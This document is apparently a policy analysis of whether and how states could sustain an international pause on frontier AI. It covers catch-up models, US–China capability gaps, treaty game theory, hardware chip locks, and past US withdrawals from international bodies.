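Gan based the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time on judgements by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*, then solved for the diffusion rate that would make the two consistent. The 81 percent comes from that calculation, and nobody has measured it. In the simpler version, if catch-up still took 12 months, diffusion would have to provide 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

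The table shows how catch-up time moves when Gan changes the inputs. All the cases keep the six-month lag.

| Change to the baseline | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Diffusion half as fast | 14.9 |
| Follower's own research a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Diffusion provides 61% of initial progress | 9.1 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of initial progress | 7.6 |
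| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 |
| No diffusion, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 |

In the last case, the follower catches up in less than six months because it uses today's compute to repeat progress that the leader made with less compute.

The baseline follower is weak, with its own research running at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the follower would reach that speed with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's compute, which under Gan's rule would give it a third of the American speed. The cases in the table nearest to that speed, where diffusion provides 61 and 41 percent of progress, suggest a catch-up time of about eight and a half months.

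Chinese developers may do worse than their country's total compute implies, because many companies share it. In an older analysis, AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1 percent, compared with 5 to 10 percent for OpenAI, and argued that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project. An American pause would give Beijing an unusually good reason to do that. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists this possibility among the main objections to slowing down, since the United States might not be able to pool its own chips the same way.

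### How far behind China is

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model came out in the following month. Moonshot had already launched the model on 24 October (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*), so the company itself was at most 53 days behind Fable 5.1's release.

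Other measurements give longer gaps. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since July.

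All of these tests could understate the American lead. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that combines 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. This applies to Chinese companies too, but a government deciding whether to pause would care about the best models in either country, released or not.

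If a pausing country stays ahead for twice the length of its lead, as in Gan's baseline, a lead of two to four months would allow an American pause of four to eight months. The lead of eight to ten months measured on private tests would allow 16 to 20 months. Only the longer estimate reaches Buterin's minimum of one year, and neither reaches two years. If China does more of its own research than Gan assumes, the pause would have to be shorter.

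### How methods reach the follower

The value of a lead depends on how China gets the methods it doesn't invent. It can read published research, download open-weight models, steal secrets, or distill American models.

Downloading American models is now the least useful of these for Chinese leaders. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, which put it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

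The importance of distillation is harder to judge. According to 佘, Chinese developers released no major flagship for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences against it, and critics concluded that the developers had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a gap of 64 days at release, down from 95 for its predecessor. Moonshot attributes the predecessor's gains mainly to its own architectural changes. One release cannot settle the question, because Moonshot might have collected outputs from American models before the defences improved. But the gap should have widened if distillation provided most of China's progress, so this is some evidence that Gan's baseline understates the contribution of Chinese research.

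The length of the lead also depends on the type of pause. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, which would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. If American models stayed online, however, Chinese developers could keep distilling them until they had learned what they could. Buterin's pause would shut down most of the chips that serve those models. If that ended diffusion completely, Gan's equation would give a catch-up time of about 20 months instead of 12. Twenty months is an upper limit because Chinese companies would keep the papers, outputs and weights they already had, and the baseline probably underestimates their own research. Gan's equation also assumes steady monthly diffusion, so it doesn't cover the theft of weights, which would eliminate the lead at once.

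If China stayed out and kept publishing its models' weights, people in the pausing countries could also download them and run the smaller models on consumer hardware, which Buterin's locks would not cover. The developer could not recall them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

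### Why a joint pause leaves less time each month

Suppose both countries pause and one later starts again, either secretly or after withdrawing. Its capability hasn't changed, but if both countries have kept adding chips, it can now do research much faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which makes it 16 times as large after two years. The time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a restart and respond, even though the gap in capability looks the same.

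Gan uses a simple game to estimate when such an agreement would stop working. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if they race. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the monthly detection rate and *w* is the number of months available to respond. Cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or 0.383/*w*.

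Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race but loses 27*m* to inspections, where *m* is higher for better inspections, so neither will accept *m* above 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, which is until month 18.9 in the baseline.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. If inspections cost half as much, it can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can never start. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's research, it can last only until month 10.9. An agreement to do equal amounts of safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, the agreement fails from the first day at the baseline inspection cost, though cheaper inspections could prevent this.

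Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9-month figure is an example, not a forecast. At the minimum *m*, inspectors would catch only about a third of cheats in time, which is enough to deter a government that weighs average payoffs but perhaps not one that feels desperate.

Growing compute shortens the warning time whatever those values are, but if nobody added chips during the pause, the warning time would stay the same. With a complete import ban, China's compute would grow by only about three-quarters in two years. In Gan's equation, the ban would raise the initial catch-up time only to about 14 months, but the catch-up time after two years would still be more than 12 months, compared with 5.7 in the baseline. Restricting chips therefore does much more to protect a long pause than a short one. Locks would help in the same way if a country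 that withdrew could not run the locked chips it had accumulated.

Being overtaken might also be less serious than Gan's game implies. If the follower cheated from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never responded, the follower would pass the leader's frozen position. But the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because it would restart with far more research capacity. Parrack similarly argues that as AI takes over research, an advantage in compute increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. The danger is that the follower could do harm during the months when it was ahead, for example with better cyberweapons.

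### When slowing alone raises the risk

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's baseline, keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the lead shrinks, so a leader that slows this much has almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

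Pausing can also make the world less safe. Gan calculates the chance of a global catastrophe while AI advances from 0 to 1 on the scale, assuming the follower races throughout. The results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches 1, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone, or lasts until both do.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
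|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of its compute into AI research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only months-old models for research | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, but it delays the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. That gives the follower time to catch up, and the world then faces two highly capable systems at once, one of them built by a country that does less safety research. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better because the leader has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches the dangerous levels.

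A 12-month pause by the leader alone does almost as well as a joint pause of the same length, which lowers the risk to 27 percent. This is a strong argument for acting without China only if the danger ends once the first side develops advanced AI. If the follower's project continues, the leader's pause achieves little unless the follower receives the leader's safety research. The risk falls from 94 percent to 62 percent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader does at full speed. It falls to 47 percent if the follower keeps its weaker safety programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A pausing country should therefore guard its methods for building more capable AI but publish what it learns about making AI safe.

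The pause also has to produce that knowledge. In Gan's best case, the leader moves half of its compute from AI research to safety research. Buterin's pause would switch off 90 to 99 percent of all compute, leaving safety researchers much less than in Gan's case. Its effect might therefore be closer to the 71 percent than to the 29 percent.

The percentages deserve little weight. The 75 percent risk for a leader racing alone is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the advance from 0 to 1 takes 36 months at full speed instead of the baseline 18, the lowest risk the leader can achieve by pausing alone rises from 29 to 49 percent. Catch-up time stays at 12 months in that case only because Gan refits the equation to that figure.

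### If the United States is the holdout

A coalition without the United States would have no lead. Its best developers would start a few months behind the American ones if China joined, and perhaps a couple of years behind if it didn't. American companies would already be ahead, and the leader in Gan's model learns nothing from the follower, so the coalition's pause alone would not slow them. In reality, if China paused, they might miss some Chinese research papers and open-weight models.

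The members would also fall further behind. If China were three months behind when it stopped, it would be 15 months behind after a one-year pause, and more if American progress accelerated. The United States could then slow down without fear of being overtaken, but it would not have to.

Timing makes this worse, because Gan's 18 months for the advance from automated engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist is shorter than Buterin's longest pause. On that timeline, a coalition that paused for two years at the start of the advance would resume after the United States had completed it. The advance could be much slower. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

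The coalition could gain time only by slowing the United States, for example by withholding chips. If American compute stopped growing at the start of the 18 months, the advance would take only about 32 months under Gan's equations, because better AI would still speed up research on the existing chips. If American companies then moved nearly all their compute from customers to research, it would take about 23 months. A successful embargo would therefore delay the advance by five to 14 months.

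## Why a state would join, stay out or leave

A coalition that could delay the United States by only a few months, or that left China's chip factories running, would be much stronger if both countries joined. But no court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so each government will do so only if it prefers membership to the alternative. Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution, and some of their results change when states are racing for power.

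### Free-riding and stable coalitions

A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. If most of the world cuts its emissions, a country that keeps burning coal gets nearly the same climate as everyone else and saves the expense of cutting its own. Every government can reason this way, so they may all do little even though each would be better off if all of them acted.

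Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep to it out of self-interest. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, a single coalition is stable if its members do better than they would with no agreement, no member would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining.

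Suppose ten identical countries can each pause AI development. A country that pauses loses 5 units, and its pause makes all ten countries, including itself, safer by 2 units each. If *k* countries pause, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 units and each of the others gets 2*k*.

| Countries pausing | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Is the coalition stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | No, both members would do better to stop |
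| 3 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | No, a member could leave and get 6 |
| 10 | 15 | – | No, a member could leave and get 18 |

The coalition of three holds together because it needs every member. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 1 unit. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gets 6 units by staying out and would get only 3 by joining. The ten countries together get 45 units, compared with 150 if all of them joined.

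If each state gave up 17 units by pausing instead of 5, the stable coalition would have nine members, but even a pause by all ten would be worth only 30 units in total. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) proves more generally that, in a game of this type, a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among 200 or so countries only when the gains from cooperation are small. For some problems, it cannot sustain cooperation even among three countries.

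This is discouraging for a pause, because a pause matters most if the gains are large. But the example leaves out the treaty provisions that can change members' incentives, and it assumes that every country is equally important.

### Participation clauses, payments and access to AI

A minimum participation clause can make every member indispensable. If the treaty in the example took effect only when all ten countries had joined, a country that left would lose 15 units instead of gaining 3.

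The threat is weak because the others might not carry it out. If one country refused to join, the remaining nine could drop the clause, go ahead and get 13 units each, and the holdout would expect them to. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that the chance to renegotiate can prevent full cooperation among three or more players. Two players don't have this problem, because neither has anyone left to cooperate with if the other leaves.

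Conditional offers have a poor record in climate policy. The emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol became binding only after enough countries had ratified it, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) finds that this condition did little to change any country's behaviour. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one too. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal.

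A clause that required the United States and China to join before the agreement took effect would be easier to believe, at least for a deep cut in compute. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute, so the other members would have little reason to go ahead without it, and Washington would know that its refusal would end the plan. The draft middle-power agreement instead sets thresholds of 20 percent of world GDP and population, which would let it start sooner but without this advantage.

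Side payments help when a pause leaves some countries worse off. They would be most useful for countries that host data centers but have no leading AI developer, such as Malaysia, because a modest payment could cover the lost rent. Nobody could easily compensate the United States, given that companies worldwide spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

Payments can also break a coalition up. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes three regions that divide a gain of 300 units by majority vote. They begin with 100 each, but two can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can respond by offering one of them more than 110, and any new division can be overturned in the same way.

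A treaty could offer members AI instead of money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for a joint international laboratory and for sharing AI technology with members that are not at the frontier. This would appeal to most countries but much less to the United States, which already has the best models. It would also work poorly under Buterin's pause, because with 90 to 99 percent of compute switched off, members would have little AI to share until the pause ended. A slowdown that left most chips running for customers could offer members access to AI from the first day.

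### Trade penalties and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of a treaty that made staying out unattractive. Members agreed to ban trade with non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until the remaining outsiders had little choice but to join.

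Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Outsiders believed the threat because the members needed the ban to protect themselves. Without the ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members would have given up an industry without saving the ozone layer.

A threat to ban AI chip sales to holdouts would be believable for the same reason. Without a ban, the chips that members stopped buying would go to the country they were trying to slow. A threat of a general embargo would be less believable, because an embargo would hurt the members without preventing any such shift.

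The ozone treaty also had unusual advantages. The damage from ozone loss included deaths from skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals that caused it were fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones, whereas AI companies would have no replacement product during a pause. Rich members paid poorer members' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

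Brack, in a study of the treaty's trade provisions, explains that a non-member faced no trade restrictions if it submitted data and the members found that it was meeting the limits anyway. A coalition could make the same offer to a United States that slowed down under its own laws but refused to join an international body. This would suit a government that rejects "globalist" control of AI, as President Trump's does. The coalition would still need a way to check American compliance.

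### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus wanted a penalty that would work for a much more expensive problem than ozone depletion. In his climate club, members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff punishes outsiders. If it is low enough, it also makes members richer by pushing down the prices they pay foreign sellers.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff, but at a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 percent or more could get every region to join.

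His example for the United States resembles the situation of a middle-power coalition, because it assumes that all other high-income countries have already joined. At a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, joining makes it $44.1 billion a year better off, partly because it escapes the tariff and partly because it can charge the remaining outsiders.

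The club largely fails at a carbon price of $100 a ton, where even a 10 percent tariff doesn't bring in every region. Cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. A deep AI pause resembles this case. The 4 percent tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion a year more to the United States, relative to staying out. Doubling that figure to allow for economic growth since 2011 still gives only about a tenth of what the world spends on AI infrastructure. A tariff might persuade the United States to accept safety tests, but is unlikely to persuade it to switch off its data centers.

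Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and would change trade law to forbid retaliation. The United States could retaliate heavily against any coalition that penalized it for staying out. Barrett warns that blunt trade penalties may start a trade war, and that more severe threats are usually less believable.

Shepherd, in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, considers how trade restrictions on non-members could draw the United States into a climate agreement. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes tariffs on members that break the rules as well as on outsiders. An AI coalition would also need to penalize both, or a country could join to escape the penalties and then ignore the pause.

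### How a race differs from pollution

A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money but doesn't gain control over the members, whereas a country that stays out of an AI pause might gain that control. However, an AI catastrophe could destroy the country that caused it, while a polluter passes most of the damage on to others.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include both differences in a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the country that breaks the agreement first would win a race that didn't, the agreement is stable when

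*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. A state then gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. They think inspectors could probably detect a violation quickly enough to keep the chance of winning below that threshold. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold would fall to 56 percent.

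The same formula shows whether a country would join. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which a government would prefer the agreement to a race.

| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 67% |

Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join, but at the values in their main example it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08. Its rival, with a 20 percent chance, would get only 0.27 from racing and should be eager to sign. This fits the positions of the United States and China reasonably well, and suggests that China would have to offer a concession to get an agreement.

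The right-hand column roughly describes a country whose rivals have already paused. It would be nearly certain to win the race, so it would have to be much more worried about catastrophe to join them. Racing alone might also be safer, because no rival would be pushing it to go faster. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. A coalition that paused first to set an example could therefore make the United States less willing to follow, which is another reason to make the pause conditional on American participation.

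A country that pauses alone also does worse than one that cuts pollution alone. In the ten-country example, three countries could pause and still come out slightly ahead. In Gan's game, a country that pauses while its rival advances gets a payoff of 0.6, compared with 1.0 if both race. Each country will therefore race if it expects the other to, even when both would prefer a joint pause and inspections are good. The two would have to stop at nearly the same time.

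The model probably makes agreement look somewhat easier than it is, because it treats losing to a rival as being as bad as extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold in their main example would fall to about 65 percent.

A government's fear for its own country can be enough to keep it from racing, which is an encouraging difference from pollution. Nordhaus's figures imply that when a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, only about $4 of it falls on the United States, so an American president who fully accepted climate science would still have a reason to free-ride on other countries. But a president who thought an AI race had a 60 percent chance of destroying everyone, the United States included, would have little reason to race unless winning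 was worth more than 2.5 times as much as the agreement.

So evidence about the danger probably matters more to the two great powers than tariffs do. The 10 percent in the main example rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. That is well below most of the thresholds in the table for a country that expects to win. Small countries face something closer to the ordinary free-riding problem, because they can't win the race and they benefit from a pause whether or not they help enforce it.

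### Leaving a scheme that works

A treaty binds a country only while it is a member. Barrett therefore argues that penalties for cheating are pointless if a state can escape them by withdrawing, which treaties usually allow after a notice period. Locked chips could make withdrawal much harder, because they would still need signatures to run after their owner's government had left the treaty.

The design of the locks would determine how soon they took effect. Under Buterin's rule, a country that left in normal times could keep using the public signatures, and its locked chips would stop only when the bodies withheld a signature from everyone. A government that expected a pause in two years would do best to leave at once, keep its locked chips running and start collecting unlocked ones. If each chip needed its own licence, the remaining members could halt the leaver's chips within weeks or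 months by refusing to renew their licences.

Under either design, a country that left after a pause had started would gain very little at first, because its locked chips would stay off until it altered or replaced them.

A country that knew the design well might be able to alter the chips' locks. American companies write the firmware for most of the world's AI chips, so the US government could order them to produce a version without the locks. In the design that Aarne and Petrie describe, the chips would reject this version unless all or most of the treaty's participants had signed it. Removing the locks by hand would be impractical for large numbers of chips, as Ansari argues, but a single software flaw could unlock them all at once.

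A flaw that let one country unlock its chips would be especially dangerous because everyone else's would still be locked, so Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on inspections may be more stable than one based on locks. If inspectors caught one country racing, the other could restart its own chips immediately, and the cheat would gain only a small lead. Locks are better if even a short breakout could be decisive, because, unlike inspections, they can prevent one.

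Replacing the chips would be slower but more certain. A country with its own factories could return to making unlocked chips, but this would take long enough for the others to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could divide the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make AI chips alone.

### What leaving would cost the United States and China

A state would lose more by leaving if more of its chips had locks. If every new chip had one and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of each country's compute would be on chips with locks after one year and 94 percent after three. The table applies these shares to one estimate of each country's compute at the start of 2027, about 3.8 million H100-equivalents for China and about 27 million for the United States.

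| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked compute if it left after one year, as a share of the world's total | 29% | 4% |
| Unlocked compute if it left after three years | 5% | 0.6% |
| Locked chips to replace after three years, in H100-equivalents | 26 million | 3.6 million |
| Possible domestic production a year | Up to 12 million, once it had its own packaging and memory | About 1.4 million |
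| Time to replace the locked chips without foreign help | About two years after that | About two and a half years |

For the first year or two, the United States could leave without losing much. Even if 60 percent of its chips stopped working, it would still have nearly three times as much compute as China had before the pause. The scheme would have little leverage over the United States until most US data centers had locks.

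After three years, the United States and China would both lose a great deal by leaving. The United States would lose far more chips, and American companies and their customers rely on them more. It could recover in a little over a year and a half if Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying it at the previous rate, but members of a pause coalition would have strong reasons to refuse. Factories in the United States would probably not reach the output in the table before the end of the decade.

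China would have fewer chips to replace and would already have a complete, if less advanced, way of making them. Huawei could return to unlocked designs without anyone's permission, although CXMT's memory production would limit how many chips it could make. But China would find it harder to unlock Nvidia-designed chips, and a smaller remaining stock would leave it more exposed while it rebuilt.

These numbers are for chips made before any such scheme could exist. If locks spread only in the early 2030s, leaving will probably be easier for both countries than the table shows, because their own factories will be able to replace the chips faster.

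### Why a great power might never install the locks

The harder a treaty is to leave, the more a government has to trust it before joining. Barrett warns that members may also weaken an agreement to make sure they never suffer its penalties. Locks could therefore make states less likely to leave but also less willing to join.

Suppose a government values a joint pause at 1 unit more than a race, but would end up 5 units worse off than in a race if it had to leave the pause with most of its chips disabled. It should refuse to install the locks if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance of having to leave. It might have to leave because a rival was cheating, a hostile government had gained control of a signing body, or it needed AI in a war.

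The main attraction of the locks for the United States or China is that they would also bind its rival. But the United States would put 72 percent of the world's compute under shared control to restrain China's 10 percent. China would gain a veto over far more compute than it gave up, and Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to use such a veto to bargain for a slowdown or for access to the leader's technology. The United States therefore has more reason to refuse than China, which would mainly worry about whether it could trust locks on chips designed in America.

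Shared design could reduce that worry. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof case for the other's chips, since it would want the case to be hard to open. Neither measure would reassure a government that feared the treaty itself.

Deciding who must sign the licences is harder. If every signatory must approve, as in Buterin's scheme, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could use its veto to shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite rule, under which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. The United States and China would find this much easier to accept, because each could always keep its own chips running. But either could then leave a pause whenever it liked, and the locks would bind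 only the countries that can't issue licences.

A majority rule lies between these, but with three signatories, two could join to outvote the third. Countries might accept that if they didn't know which of them would be outvoted. The United States has good reason to expect that it would be, because it has the most compute to lose.

The most promising compromise would limit what a country could lose. Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent allowance under which small clusters could run anything, and approved uses, such as running models that regulators had found safe, could continue without new permission. A country that left would keep the AI services its hospitals and companies use but lose the ability to train new frontier models. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware. It would also leave much of the world's compute running, more than Buterin wanted.

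## How international bodies fared after the United States left or stopped paying

Even if locks made a treaty hard to leave, the bodies that signed the permissions would still need money from their members, and a government can withhold money without leaving. The United States has left or stopped funding many international bodies since the 1970s, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what happens next. The bodies nearly always survived, but how much of their work continued varied a lot more.

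Most international bodies are funded by mandatory dues from every member and by voluntary contributions, which usually pay for particular projects. The dues are set by a formula based mainly on national income. For 2026, it assigned 22 percent of the UN's regular budget to the United States and 20 percent to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* Many other bodies use similar shares, so when the United States leaves, a body tends to lose between a fifth and a quarter of its dues, along with any voluntary American contributions.

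### The International Labour Organization, 1977 to 1980

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, sets standards on matters such as working hours and workplace injuries. In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the required two years' notice that the United States would leave. The US government complained that the ILO condemned some governments' labour practices while sparing the Soviet bloc, and that members used it for political attacks on Israel. President Jimmy Carter let the withdrawal take effect in November 1977.

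The United States had been paying a quarter of the ILO's budget. The ILO cut its spending by roughly a fifth and eliminated more than 200 posts, and voluntary payments from other governments covered part of the gap. Its main work continued, and members adopted conventions on the labour rights of public employees in 1978 and on safety in dock work in 1979.

The ILO also moved towards the American position. It investigated rights violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and took steps to make worker and employer delegates more independent of their governments. The United States rejoined in February 1980. (Schaefer (2026), in *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*, credits President Ronald Reagan with the return, but Carter was still in office.)

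The ILO is the most encouraging case for a coalition that hopes a departing great power will come back. It lost a quarter of its income, kept working, fixed much of what the United States had complained about, and had its largest member back in a little over two years. But those complaints were about how the ILO behaved, not about labour standards themselves. If an American government objected to the pause itself, no reform of the signing bodies would satisfy it.

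The United States could also leave the ILO and stay away for years without any American employer having to change anything. Schaefer notes that the country has ratified only 14 ILO conventions, of which 10 are in force, and that its own laws already protect its workers.

### UNESCO's repeated losses

The Reagan administration withdrew the United States from UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984. It accused UNESCO of political bias, hostility to a free press and poor management. Britain and Singapore left a year later. The United States had paid 25 percent of the dues and Britain about 5 percent, so UNESCO lost close to 30 percent of its regular income and cut several hundred jobs.

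UNESCO replaced its leader in 1987 and by the end of the decade had dropped the press policies that the United States most objected to. Britain rejoined in 1997. The United States did not return until October 2003, almost 19 years after it left. President George W. Bush had announced the decision in a speech asking the UN to confront Iraq. UNESCO's reforms probably made the return possible, but its timing had more to do with the looming war in Iraq than with anything UNESCO did.

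Two American laws, passed in 1990 and 1994, forbid payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO's members admitted it on 31 October 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying at once, although it wanted the United States to remain a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013 for non-payment. For 2014 and 2015, UNESCO planned to spend $507 million out of an approved budget of $653 million, a cut of 22 percent, almost exactly the American share.

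Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Turkey and others gave UNESCO emergency money, but not enough to restore its budget. The United States owed about $600 million when the first Trump administration withdrew, together with Israel, at the end of 2018. The withdrawal changed very little financially, because UNESCO had already gone seven years without American dues.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 under the Biden administration, which promised to pay the debt and argued that American absence had let China gain influence over UNESCO's work, including its work on AI. In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, and the exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO has found other donors since 2011 and says that the United States now provides about 8 percent of its total budget.

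UNESCO's best-known activities continued throughout. Members kept adding places to the World Heritage List, and the United States stayed in the separate treaty that governs the list even while it was outside UNESCO. In November 2021, while the United States was still out, 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. They did not need the country that had most of the leading AI developers because the recommendation is not binding and did not require any developer to stop anything.

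### The World Health Organization since January 2026

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It had supplied around 15 percent of the WHO's funding, counting gifts as well as dues. The WHO had to cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reporting.

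Both figures are right, but comparing them overstates the cut. The $5.3 billion was a proposal for 2026 and 2027. The core budget for the previous two years was just under $5 billion, so the budget actually fell by about 15 percent. That is still severe, especially as other governments reduced their health aid at around the same time.

The staff losses were proportionally larger. 林 cites an internal document, obtained by Reuters, that shows a loss of 2,371 of 9,401 staff, or a quarter of the workforce. 林 says this happened within half a year of early 2025. A later date is more plausible, because Reuters reported in November 2025 that the WHO expected to reach that number by June 2026, including retirements and voluntary departures. Headquarters went from 76 departments to 34.

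The other members closed part of the gap by agreeing in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20 percent. At the same meeting, Chinese Vice Premier Liu Guozhong promised $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, according to 林, public databases and Chinese records showed no payment under the pledge. The WHO's list of donations gave specific amounts for Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar but marked China's entry as still to be confirmed.

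China's mission in Geneva said that the $500 million included its ordinary dues as well as support for projects. If so, the pledge may contain no money beyond what China already owed. The WHO collects about $690 million a year in dues, and a Chinese share of about 20 percent would come to nearly $140 million a year, or about $690 million over five years, which is more than the pledge. There is no evidence that China has stepped in to replace the United States, although a missing record doesn't prove that it has paid nothing, since its dues would appear separately.

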